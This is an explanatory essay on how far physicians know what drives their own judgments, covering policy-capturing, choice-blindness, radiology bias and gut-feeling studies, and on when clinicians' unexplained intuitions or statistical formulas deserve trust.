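Experts often object that a weighted sum is too crude to represent their judgment, because they read cues in combination and the meaning of one finding depends on another. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) retells a story that seems to support them. A celebrated radiologist, asked why a shadow on an X-ray was a cancer that had spread, answered, "Because it looks like it!"

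Paul Hoffman, Slovic and Leonard Rorer tested the objection in 1968 with radiologists who judged from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. The study used nine radiologists and seven signs, according to *Analyzing use of diagnostic signs*, a 1971 account written for radiologists. The radiologists read signs in combination in many instances, but this had only a slight effect overall. A weighted sum of the separate signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. The analysis could also trace disagreements between two radiologists to differences in how they used particular signs.

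The result is easy to overinterpret because a weighted sum can approximate judgments made without adding. Suppose a doctor gives a rating of 100 to patients who have both high cholesterol and diabetes, and 0 to everyone else. Neither condition alone affects the rating. But if the four possible kinds of patient are equally common, a weighted sum still accounts for two thirds of the variation in the ratings. Slovic warned that percentages of variation can make the use of combinations look negligible. In his study of two stockbrokers, combinations accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in one broker's recommendations. When he instead measured effects by how far they moved the average recommendation, combinations accounted for 27 percent of the total.

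Kirwan and colleagues accept the point, saying that the equations show a doctor who judges "as if" weighing the cues in a certain way, while what really happens in the doctor's head remains inaccessible. An equation can therefore be good enough to substitute for the judge without explaining what caused any one judgment. It can still rule out a cue. If changing the family history hardly changes a doctor's ratings, either alone or in combination with other cues, then the family history was not driving them, however the doctor was thinking.

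How well people seem to know what drove their judgments also depends on how importance is measured. One of Slovic's stockbrokers stated weights that were extremely close to his captured ones by one index of importance and far from them by another. For the imaginary doctor with eight patients, cholesterol moved the ratings twice as much as diabetes did but accounted for four times as much of their variation, because the second calculation squares the weights. If that doctor said cholesterol was "twice as important", the statement would be right only by the first measure.

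In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) describes tests of self-knowledge as comparing two reconstructions of the judge's policy, one the researcher infers from the judgments and one the judge gives in words or numbers. Either can be inaccurate. If a doctor is inconsistent, the weights inferred from the ratings will be unreliable and no stated policy can match the ratings closely. In the studies that Kirwan and colleagues review, most physicians rated repeated cases fairly consistently, with correlations above 0.7, but a few had correlations close to zero. Harries used further data to test whether the Plymouth doctors' overstatement was merely a side effect of fitting weighted sums to more complicated policies, and rejected that explanation.

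The use of invented patients is a more stubborn problem. When rheumatologists judged real patients in the clinic and then judged the same findings on paper weeks later, the two sets of judgments typically correlated at 0.9. Agreement was lower for ear infections. In a study of 98 family doctors, the correlation between the tests a model predicted they would order and those they chose in practice was 0.74. Paper cases can therefore reproduce much of what doctors do with written findings, but they leave out anything that nobody wrote down. The doctors who left a man with COVID-19 without a breathing tube could see him chatting on his phone, which a list of 13 cues would probably not have included. Policy capturing can show that physicians are wrong about how they use the cues on the list, but it cannot show how much they rely on signs that are missing from it.

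### Recognizing one's own policy

Perhaps physicians know their policies but cannot turn that knowledge into scores from 0 to 10. The psychologists Reilly and Doherty tested this with other people in 1989 and 1992, in studies that Harries reviews. They showed people a set of captured policies and asked them to pick out their own. People succeeded far more often than chance, even though their stated weights had described their judgments less accurately than the captured weights did. This suggested that they could recognize their policies better than they could state them.

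Harries repeated the test with general practitioners about ten months after they had rated the invented patients. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of policies for prescribing cholesterol drugs, one of which was their own, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Seventeen of 30 doctors included their own captured policy among the three. When they did the same with charts of stated weights, 18 of 30 included their own. On a similar task about preventing migraine, 12 of 30 succeeded with each kind of chart.

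The doctors clearly recognized something. But if they had accurate knowledge that they merely struggled to express, we might expect them to recognize the captured charts more easily than the charts of their own mistaken statements, and they did not. Those who recognized their captured policy were also not significantly better at stating it. Harries points out that a doctor with a rough or partly wrong idea of their policy could still choose correctly, as long as the true chart was closer to that idea than the other 11 were. Picking a policy out of a set is easier than describing it, so a correct choice doesn't prove that the person has fuller knowledge they cannot put into words.

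### Newer evidence that people know more

The strongest recent challenge to the pessimistic view comes from studies of the general public. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

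Around half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. The correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those people. Morris and colleagues also criticize studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40 percent of their participants did so. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute. People who used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who did not use it.

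By the same measure, the Plymouth doctors did better than their reputation suggests. Their average correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7 for cholesterol drugs and about 0.7 for migraine, higher than for the people choosing films and lower than for those choosing homes. A doctor with a correlation that high can still be seriously wrong about a factor such as family history, because much of the correlation can come from knowing that cholesterol mattered most and personality hardly at all. More recently, Palo Alto University's *Using Policy Capturing to Map Clinical Competency Data* found that clinicians judging whether people were competent to manage their own affairs were more aware of how they used some factors than others.

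Morris and colleagues added a check that the Plymouth study lacked. They showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurately working out the participant's weights. These observers did worse than the participants themselves, which suggests that the participants had some direct knowledge of how they had chosen. The Plymouth study had no such observers, so a doctor who stated a weight correctly may have been reporting on their own decisions or repeating what any doctor would say about heart disease.

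## Are the reasons physicians give found after the decision?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain most of their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way, rather than by remembering how they decided. A doctor may sincerely say that family history influenced a prescription, for example, because family history usually matters. On this account, the explanation is correct if the plausible cause was the real one. Otherwise it is a post-hoc rationalization, and the doctor cannot tell the difference.

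Their evidence came from shoppers and students, so it can only suggest what physicians might do. A few later experiments tested clinicians more directly.

### Confident reasons and mistaken causes

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, whose 2014 review disputes much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions, question whether studies like this ask people about the right thing. A shopper might look from left to right and tend to favor the latest pair because it seems slightly better than the one before. Position would then explain the pattern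 of choices, but the shopper could still be right to say they chose a pair because it seemed better.

In one study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version said these traits had made them like him less. In fact, their dislike of him had changed how they saw the traits.

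Nisbett also ran a study with Nancy Bellows in which women read a job applicant's file and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers reported how much each fact had influenced their judgments, and outsiders who had not seen the file guessed how much each would. The reports and guesses agreed closely, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. For intelligence, the readers' reports closely matched the facts' real effects (a correlation of 0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses. For the other three qualities, the correlation between the readers' reports and the real effects ranged from −0.31 to 0.14.

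The readers in the job applicant study seemed to know nothing about their own judgments that a stranger could not have guessed. Morris and colleagues later found the opposite in studies of people choosing homes and films. Critics who reanalyzed the job applicant data with different statistical tests concluded that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly.

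### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when people give reasons that could not be the real ones. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter handed people the picture they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected picture instead.

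People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 percent. Counting suspicions they voiced later raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. Some people justified the choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fit only the face they had chosen, such as praising the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling. Independent raters found that people explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

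The researchers called this choice blindness, but people who say nothing may still have noticed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) describe a computer version in which 41 people chose between color photographs. They reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time, but afterwards correctly identified 84 percent of them. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Ten people never reported a swap, and nine of them explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

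This seriously challenges the original interpretation, though the evidence was weaker when the researchers used faces, where people later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had let pass. Johansson also told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with the original participants had ruled out the possibility that they were merely afraid to speak up. Choice blindness may be short-lived in any case. In Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people failed to notice altered ratings on nearly 41 percent of trials, but when they later tried to recall their ratings, they adopted the altered one as their own on only 3 percent.

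People who knew about a swap and played along were not rationalizing, but their explanations would still have misled a listener. If reasons for a choice that someone never made sound just like reasons for a real one, an explanation's fluency and detail are poor evidence that it is true.

Nobody appears to have tried a choice-blindness experiment on physicians' clinical decisions. Physicians might be harder to fool, since a diagnosis matters more than a preference between strangers' faces and usually rests on findings the physician has already written down.

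### Features that follow from the diagnosis

Some radiologists closely resemble the students who disliked the teacher's accent because they disliked the teacher. Radiologists usually justify a diagnosis by listing the features they saw on the film, as if they had collected the features first and then drawn a conclusion. *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1992) tested whether experts work in that order.

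They chose bronchiolitis, a viral infection that inflames the small airways of very young children. Radiologists look for five features: overinflated lungs, thickened airway walls, streaks near the center of the lungs, partial lung collapse, and patches where fluid or pus fills the air spaces. Other diseases can also cause each of these features.

In the first experiment, three leading pediatric radiologists in Toronto read 50 chest X-rays twice, a week apart. Half the X-rays came from children with bronchiolitis and half from healthy children. The radiologists received no medical history and only had to mark each of five features as present, absent or equivocal. On half of the rereadings, they changed at least three of their five answers.

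The changes also tended to go in the same direction. On 25 rereadings, a radiologist changed exactly four calls. If the radiologists had judged each feature separately, each change would have been as likely to go toward disease as toward health. All four would then have had a 1 in 8 chance of going the same way, which would have happened on about three of the 25 rereadings, but it happened on 20. The radiologists seem to have formed an overall impression of the child as sick or well and judged doubtful features to match it, even though nobody had asked them for a diagnosis.

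In the second experiment, Norman and colleagues tried to change that impression by attaching a short history to each film. Four expert pediatric radiologists marked the features and then rated how likely bronchiolitis was. For the 24 clear films, the history matched the image, which made the task believable. For each of the 26 ambiguous films, two experts read "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (fast breathing), which suggests bronchiolitis, and the other two read that the film was a routine check of a healthy child before an operation. A third experiment repeated the procedure with four first-year trainees.

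| Ambiguous films from | Readers | Features per film, suggestive history | Features per film, innocent history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy children | Experts | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| Healthy children | Trainees | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| Children with bronchiolitis | Experts | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Children with bronchiolitis | Trainees | 2.29 | 1.79 |

Experts reported about half a feature more per film with the suggestive history than with the innocent one. The difference was largest for healthy children. On their films, experts reported each feature an average of 28 percent of the time with the suggestive history and 14 percent with the innocent one. On films of sick children, the figures were 32 and 34 percent. The table's counts per film for sick children differ slightly in the opposite direction, but neither difference was significant.

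A history of fever and cough can make bronchiolitis seem more likely without changing what is on the film. The radiologists who thought the disease more likely reported more of its features, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.86. Together with the rereadings, this is good evidence that the diagnosis partly influenced which features experts cited in support of it. A radiologist who writes that a child has bronchiolitis because the lungs are over-expanded may have judged them over-expanded partly because they already suspected bronchiolitis.

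If a doctor suspects bronchiolitis and says so on a child's X-ray request form, a report that the film shows one of the five features may reflect that suspicion rather than independently confirm it. With the suggestive history, experts reported a feature only 1.1 times as often in sick children as in healthy ones (32 against 28 percent). With the innocent history, they reported one 2.4 times as often (34 against 14 percent).

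Those ratios are rough because they rest on four experts and 26 films. Norman and colleagues found only borderline evidence that the history affected healthy children's films more than sick children's. The main result also weakened when they counted only features that experts called definitely present, although it remained clear among the trainees. The experts reported about as many features on healthy children's films with no history as with the suggestive one, so the innocent history may have led them to report fewer features, and the suggestive one may not have led them to report more. The comparison with no history is uncertain, because the form listed only signs of bronchiolitis and could have suggested the disease by itself.

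Norman and colleagues do not conclude that the radiologists were doing anything wrong. Many signs are unclear until a physician knows the context. A heart can look enlarged on a film because the patient was turned slightly to one side, and the same level of creatinine, a waste product that can reveal kidney disease, may be normal in one person and worrying in another. After finding a tumor, radiologists can sometimes see its beginnings on an older film they had judged normal. In ordinary practice the history is usually true, so it makes sense to use it when interpreting an unclear shadow. But it is a mistake to then count the shadow as evidence independent of the history.

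### One symptom with two meanings

Family doctors seem to do something similar with a patient's symptoms. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney, 2009), 84 family doctors assessed a simulated patient, a 60-year-old man whose chest pain had begun while he was lifting a washing machine. He thought he had pulled a muscle. Doctors who asked further could learn that the pain came on when he gardened, stopped when he rested and was getting worse, all of which suggest heart disease. But 45 of the doctors diagnosed only a muscle problem and sent him home with painkillers.

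The researchers then took 52 of the doctors back through the case and asked how they had interpreted each piece of information. Of the doctors who had allowed for a heart problem and had asked what brought on the pain, 14 of 19 took the gardening as a sign of one. Among those who had settled on a muscle problem, only 2 of 22 did. Many in this second group said that gardening wasn't strenuous enough to strain the heart. One doctor said of the worsening pain that a torn muscle "can get worse before it gets better", while another ruled out a pulled muscle because it should have been improving.

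Nobody can tell from these interviews when the doctors came to see the symptoms this way. Kostopoulou and colleagues say the doctors may have been remembering their earlier thoughts, working through the case again, or justifying what they had done. The doctors also chose their own questions, so the two groups did not see all the same information.

Kostopoulou and colleagues review experiments on legal cases in which people's view of conflicting evidence shifted toward one side before they had to give a verdict, even when they believed their only task was to memorize the case. A physician's reason may likewise take shape while the decision is forming, before there is anything to defend. If so, a physician could correctly remember having the reason before deciding, yet be wrong to treat it as evidence independent of that judgment.

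### When naming the features helps

If physicians often see a feature because they have the diagnosis in mind, starting from a full description of the patient might seem safer. Two experiments appear to contradict each other on whether it is.

Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000), in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, showed medical students and experts photographs of patients' heads and shoulders. Each photograph showed a key feature of the patient's disease, and three quarters came from textbooks. Both groups became about 20 percent more accurate when the researchers described the key features in words, even though these were visible in the photographs. Both groups also reported more of these features when they had the correct diagnosis in mind.

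In *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis* (Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman, 2004), clinicians made a diagnosis from a complete and accurate written description of the features in a photograph, then saw the photograph itself. Experienced clinicians did worse with the photograph after reading the description than others who had started with the photograph.

Both results can be true because the descriptions were different. In the earlier experiment, someone who knew the diagnosis had picked out the features that mattered, so the description directed attention to the right part of the picture. Picking out those features is much of the work of diagnosis. A complete list mixes important features with ones that hardly matter and leaves the reader to choose among them. It also led clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they had seen the patient's face.

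Words also lose detail. Two rashes can both be "red and scaly" and look quite different to a dermatologist. In *Influence of Familiar Features on Diagnosis*, Dore, Brooks and colleagues describe evidence that people draw on earlier experience of individual features, in the specific form they saw them, as well as on whole cases. An experienced clinician who starts from a list can't use that knowledge, and may then find it hard to abandon a diagnosis made without it. This explanation is likely, though neither experiment was designed to test it against the others.

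The comparison suggests that a short list of reasons chosen by someone who already knows the answer can be an excellent guide for another person. It does not show that the expert used that list to reach the answer. Clinicians routinely mention fewer features than they later agree are present, and making them start with all the features did not improve their judgment.

### Thinking aloud

Most of these findings concern what people say afterwards. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that problems with these later accounts don't justify dismissing everything people say about their thinking. According to Kostopoulou and colleagues, the pair thought that people looking back on a task often redo it in their heads and report the second attempt. Ericsson and Simon put more trust in what people say when they think aloud during the task, voicing thoughts as they come without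 stopping to explain them. Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is compatible with this, since it covers questions asked seconds or minutes after a response.

In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004) asked 20 Swedish general practitioners to think aloud as they read six cases on a computer, one screen at a time. If a doctor fell silent for more than 10 to 15 seconds, the researcher gave a reminder to keep talking. At the end of each case, the doctors decided whether to prescribe a drug.

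The recordings helped explain disagreements that could not be understood from the decisions alone. One patient was overweight and had angina (chest pain from heart disease). A doctor who prescribed the drug said, "He has angina and he has overweight so I will treat him". A doctor who did not prescribe it said, "I would like him to reduce his weight first". Another patient smoked, and the doctors made 21 remarks that treated this as a reason for the drug and 10 that treated it as a reason against. Regression studies had found that doctors differ over smokers, and the recordings contain the arguments on both sides.

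The doctors rarely mentioned a rule, and only two mentioned a numerical estimate of risk, although the official guidelines called for such an estimate in four of the cases. Someone composing a respectable justification afterwards would probably have mentioned the guidelines more often, which makes it more plausible that the recordings captured what the doctors were thinking.

Even so, across all the cases, there were only 11 instances in which a doctor treated the same fact as both a reason for the drug and a reason against it. Backlund and colleagues think the doctors were looking at each patient from a perspective that favored the decision they were about to make. A doctor can lean toward a decision on the first screen and spend the other five looking for reasons to support it. Thinking aloud therefore doesn't show whether doctors found their reasons before or after privately deciding,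 only that they didn't invent them after announcing the decision.

### What a late reason is good for

A radiologist may think "bronchiolitis" first and only then notice that the lungs are over-expanded. A colleague can still check the film for over-expansion without knowing how the radiologist reached the diagnosis.

A colleague's check of the film is worth much less if the colleague has read the same note about fever and cough. The trainees in the bronchiolitis study were swayed as easily as the experts, so two readers with the same history may agree because they share an expectation. A colleague who examines the film before reading the history gives a more independent opinion. One such reading may still not settle the matter, because leading radiologists often disagreed with their own readings a week later.

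The doctors who sent the man with chest pain home gave reasons that another doctor could check in the same way. Several of them dismissed the pain he felt in the garden because they did not count gardening as exertion. But his bad knees kept him from anything more strenuous, and he had said that gardening was his only exertion. A colleague who knew this and heard the doctor's reason could have seen the mistake and sent the patient to have his heart examined.

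## When does an unexplained judgment deserve trust?

Some clinical judgments come without reasons that a colleague could check. A nurse may say only that a baby looks ill, or a family doctor may say only that something is wrong with a child. The colleague can still ask whether people in that job tend to be right about such things, and how often this person has been right before.

### Regularities and feedback

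The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust professionals. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. First, the setting must have stable regularities, so that the cues available at the time are associated with particular outcomes. Second, the person must have had enough practice to learn those regularities, with quick, unambiguous feedback on whether the judgment was right.

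Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions fairly well. Infected babies often show early signs, and the staff soon learn from blood tests whether their suspicion was correct. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could spot life-threatening infections before the tests came back positive but could not at first explain how. Researchers then discussed particular cases with them and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The findings held up with nurses at a second hospital and were used in a training program. Kahneman and Klein don't report how many healthy babies the nurses also worried about, so their account shows that the nurses had noticed something real but not how accurate they were.

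A psychiatrist trying to predict which patients will attempt suicide is much worse off. Few patients will, and those who do may be responding to events that happen after the prediction. The psychiatrist may also never hear about the attempt. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, similarly describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who, after several years of assessing callers, has only occasionally learned which ones killed themselves.

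The conditions apply to tasks more than to professions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that listed psychiatrists among the experts who performed poorly, but listed physicians and nurses among both the good and the poor performers. A therapist may get plenty of feedback on how patients respond within a session but hardly any on how they are doing five years later. Judging immediate responses well can then make the therapist overconfident about judging long-term outcomes.

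Much of medicine fails the second condition. Physicians often don't learn of a misdiagnosis because the patient recovers anyway, goes elsewhere or dies (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*). Prompt feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the infection.

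A physician's confidence is a poor substitute for evidence of skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he still felt sure after statistics showed that his predictions were almost worthless. He and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, even when the information is poor. Fraundorf and colleagues are less pessimistic, concluding that physicians' self-assessments predict their performance, though only weakly to moderately. They describe an experiment in which learners who could skip test questions tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong. A doctor's doubts are therefore worth hearing, even though confidence alone is not enough reason to trust a judgment.

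### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the judges had.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies comparing clinicians' judgments with formulas, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, they were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. They were much more accurate at some tasks, including diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts.

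The clinicians may have noticed useful information but combined it badly, as pathologists did in a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. The pathologists looked at biopsy slides, rated nine features of each and gave an overall rating of severity. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but that a formula combining the pathologists' ratings of the nine features modestly predicted survival.

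Doctors sometimes outperform formulas. In one study, a specialist who had examined intensive care patients and taken their histories predicted outcomes better than a scoring system did. Dawes and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair, because the specialist may have noticed things at the bedside that nobody gave to the formula. They add that a later version of the scoring system did better than physicians at predicting which patients would survive to leave the hospital. Their objection about fairness is reasonable if the aim is to compare ways of combining information, but a hospital choosing between a doctor and a formula also cares about what the doctor can notice.

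A clinician's judgment can still be useful even when a formula does better. Kahneman and Klein note that most of the tasks where formulas did better were noisy, and the formulas were often wrong too. A formula also requires a reliable record of outcomes and many similar cases. Without these, a clinician's judgment may be the only option.

### Why consistency matters

Goldberg asked whether a formula could improve on clinicians without using the right answers. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated, from a personality questionnaire, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a regression equation to each psychologist's ratings, much as researchers later did with the Plymouth doctors, and then used the equation in place of the psychologist to rate the patients.

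For 25 of the 29 psychologists, or 86 percent, an equation fitted only to the psychologist's own judgments agreed better with the patients' actual diagnoses than the psychologist did. When Goldberg built the equations from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

The lens model equation explains how this can happen. It splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

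r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy, r, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and Rs is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgments. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, so it is high when the judge weights the cues correctly. C measures whether the errors in predicting the judgments are related to the errors in predicting the truth. A judge who correctly reads two cues in combination can have a positive C.

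Goldberg's typical psychologist had a G of 0.68, an Re of 0.46, an Rs of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. The first part of the equation is then 0.24 and the second about 0.05, which total 0.29. (The actual average was 0.28, because multiplying averages is only approximate.) Replacing the psychologist with the weighted sum that models their judgments raises Rs to 1, since a weighted sum predicts itself perfectly. The second part becomes zero and the first becomes 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The 0.07 gained from consistency is more than the 0.05 lost from anything subtle the psychologist was doing.

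In general, the equation beats the judge whenever

G × Re × (1 − Rs) > C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is what the judge knows that a weighted sum cannot express. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days. Those random differences are unrelated to the patient, so they can only weaken the relation between the ratings and the truth.

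However, an Rs below 1 can come from following a complicated rule perfectly as well as from inconsistency. Replacing someone who follows such a rule with a weighted sum could throw away real skill, but the low value of C shows that this was mostly not happening here.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than replacing one of them with an equation:

| Who or what rated the patients | Correlation with the diagnosis |
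|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Equation based on a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best weighted sum of the questionnaire scores | 0.46 |

Averaging judgments cancels out much of the random error and keeps whatever subtle knowledge the judges share. But nobody in this study was very accurate, mainly because the questionnaire limited how accurate they could be. Perfect consistency raised the typical psychologist's accuracy by only 0.03.

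The same pattern appears well beyond psychiatry. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks, most of them in laboratories. Judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, while equations based on their judgments would have reached 0.64. The equations' advantage was smaller when judges had to find or interpret the cues themselves, as physicians do at the bedside.

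Karelaia and Hogarth's results also complicate the condition about feedback. People improved with practice, but learning the outcome of each judgment made no detectable difference, while explaining how the cues related to the outcome did help. People learn little from a single outcome in a noisy task, because a good judgment may turn out badly. Prompt feedback may therefore be enough for a nurse whose suspicion a blood test can confirm, but not for someone learning to weigh a dozen weak risk factors.

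### Gut feelings about sick children

Family doctors see many feverish children and very few who are seriously ill. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,890 children and young people who came to primary care in Flanders. It looked at cases where the clinician judged the illness not to be severe but still felt that something was wrong, without being sure why.

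Among the children judged not to be severely ill, six (0.2 percent) later went into the hospital with a serious infection such as meningitis or pneumonia. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported that acting on gut feeling would have caught two of the six and caused 44 false alarms.

A likelihood ratio measures how informative such a feeling is. It is the share of people with a disease who show a sign, divided by the share of people without the disease who show it. Clinicians had the feeling for about 33 percent of the seriously ill children they had misjudged and about 1.3 percent of the others, a ratio of about 25. Multiplying the odds of disease by this ratio gives the odds once the doctor has the feeling. A risk of 0.2 percent is odds of about 1 to 500, so the new odds are about 1 to 20. Of the 46 children who prompted the feeling, 2 were seriously ill.

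This is a strong signal by medical standards, and taking a second look 44 times may be worthwhile to catch two dangerous infections. But the ratio depends on two children, and would have been about 13 if the clinicians had had the feeling about only one of them. Shen notes in *Clinical question*, a summary for hospital doctors, that only 21 children in the study were hospitalized.

A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), had a less encouraging result. It followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong with 20 percent of them. Within 30 days, 1.8 percent of the children they were worried about were admitted to the hospital, compared with 0.7 percent of the rest.

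Turnbull and colleagues report this as an odds ratio, which divides the odds of admission when the clinician felt something was wrong with the child by the odds when the clinician did not. The ratio was 2.5, where 1 would mean the feeling made no difference. After they allowed for other facts about the child, such as age, wheezing and skin drawing in around the ribs with each breath, it fell to 1.1, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.89. The feeling had predicted admission mostly because it went along with signs the clinicians had already written down.

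Gut feelings still had a large effect on treatment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82 percent of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26 percent of the others. Much of this gap reflected how ill the children seemed, but a substantial difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

The two studies measured slightly different things. The English clinicians reported the feeling far more often, and they did so after filling in a form about the child's symptoms, so many of them may have treated the question as a summary of the form. When Turnbull and colleagues counted only children whose illness the clinician had rated as mild, which is closer to the Flemish definition, they still found no clear relation with admission. But admission for a respiratory infection is a different outcome from meningitis or sepsis. The Flemish result could be real, but it needs to be repeated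 with a much larger number of seriously ill children before anyone relies on the figure of 25.

A formula can also use a gut feeling that nobody can explain. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for ruling out serious infection in children. A child needs a closer look if the clinician has a gut feeling that something is wrong, or if the child is breathless, has a temperature above 39.5°C, or is between 1 and 2½ years old and has diarrhea. The rule identifies 97 percent of seriously ill children and clears 87 percent of the rest. As with the Hodgkin's formula, the clinician makes the observations and a fixed procedure combines them.

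### Gut feelings about cancer

*Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined four studies of family doctors' suspicions. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling, with a plausible range of 2.26 to 7.94. Results varied between the studies more than chance would explain, mainly because the ratio was much lower in a Danish one. That study's patients were on a referral pathway for possible cancer, so even those without a recorded gut feeling had probably worried their doctors.

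An odds ratio of 4 can sound more impressive than it is. In a Norwegian study included in the review, doctors suspected cancer in 1,515 patients, of whom 58 had it. They did not suspect it in another 3,854, of whom 24 had it. The odds ratio is 6.35, but the likelihood ratio is only about 2.6, because the doctors suspected cancer in 71 percent of the patients who had it and 28 percent of those who did not. Nearly all the suspicions were false alarms, and the doctors missed more than a quarter of the cancers.

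A Spanish study of 155 family doctors and 1,487 patients, *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (2022), points to a similar figure. Doctors had a sense of alarm in 22 percent of all consultations and in 59 percent of those with patients who were diagnosed with cancer within two months, a rate roughly 2.7 times as high.

Doctors' gut feelings may become more accurate with experience. Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which 43 percent of patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26 percent for less experienced doctors. This fits the condition about practice, but the experienced doctors may also have waited for a stronger feeling before referring anyone. In the English study of children, more experienced clinicians had gut feelings more often, and Turnbull and colleagues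 warn that experience without good feedback does not make those feelings more accurate.

Some family doctors told interviewers that specialists had rejected referrals that were based on a gut feeling, and that the patients later turned out to have cancer. Others left the feeling out of their referral letters. Doctors are less likely to remember a rejected patient who turned out to be fine, so these stories don't show that the specialists were usually wrong. But a specialist who ignores a feeling because it comes without reasons loses some information. A feeling with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 is a good reason to look again at a patient with borderline symptoms, but not to order an invasive test for someone with no symptoms.

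### Can other experts tell?

Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking their colleagues. This can work well when the colleagues have seen how things turned out. A firefighter, for example, might say that a fire would not have spread so far if a different captain had been there. Another expert would find it much harder to judge a diagnosis before the biopsy comes back.

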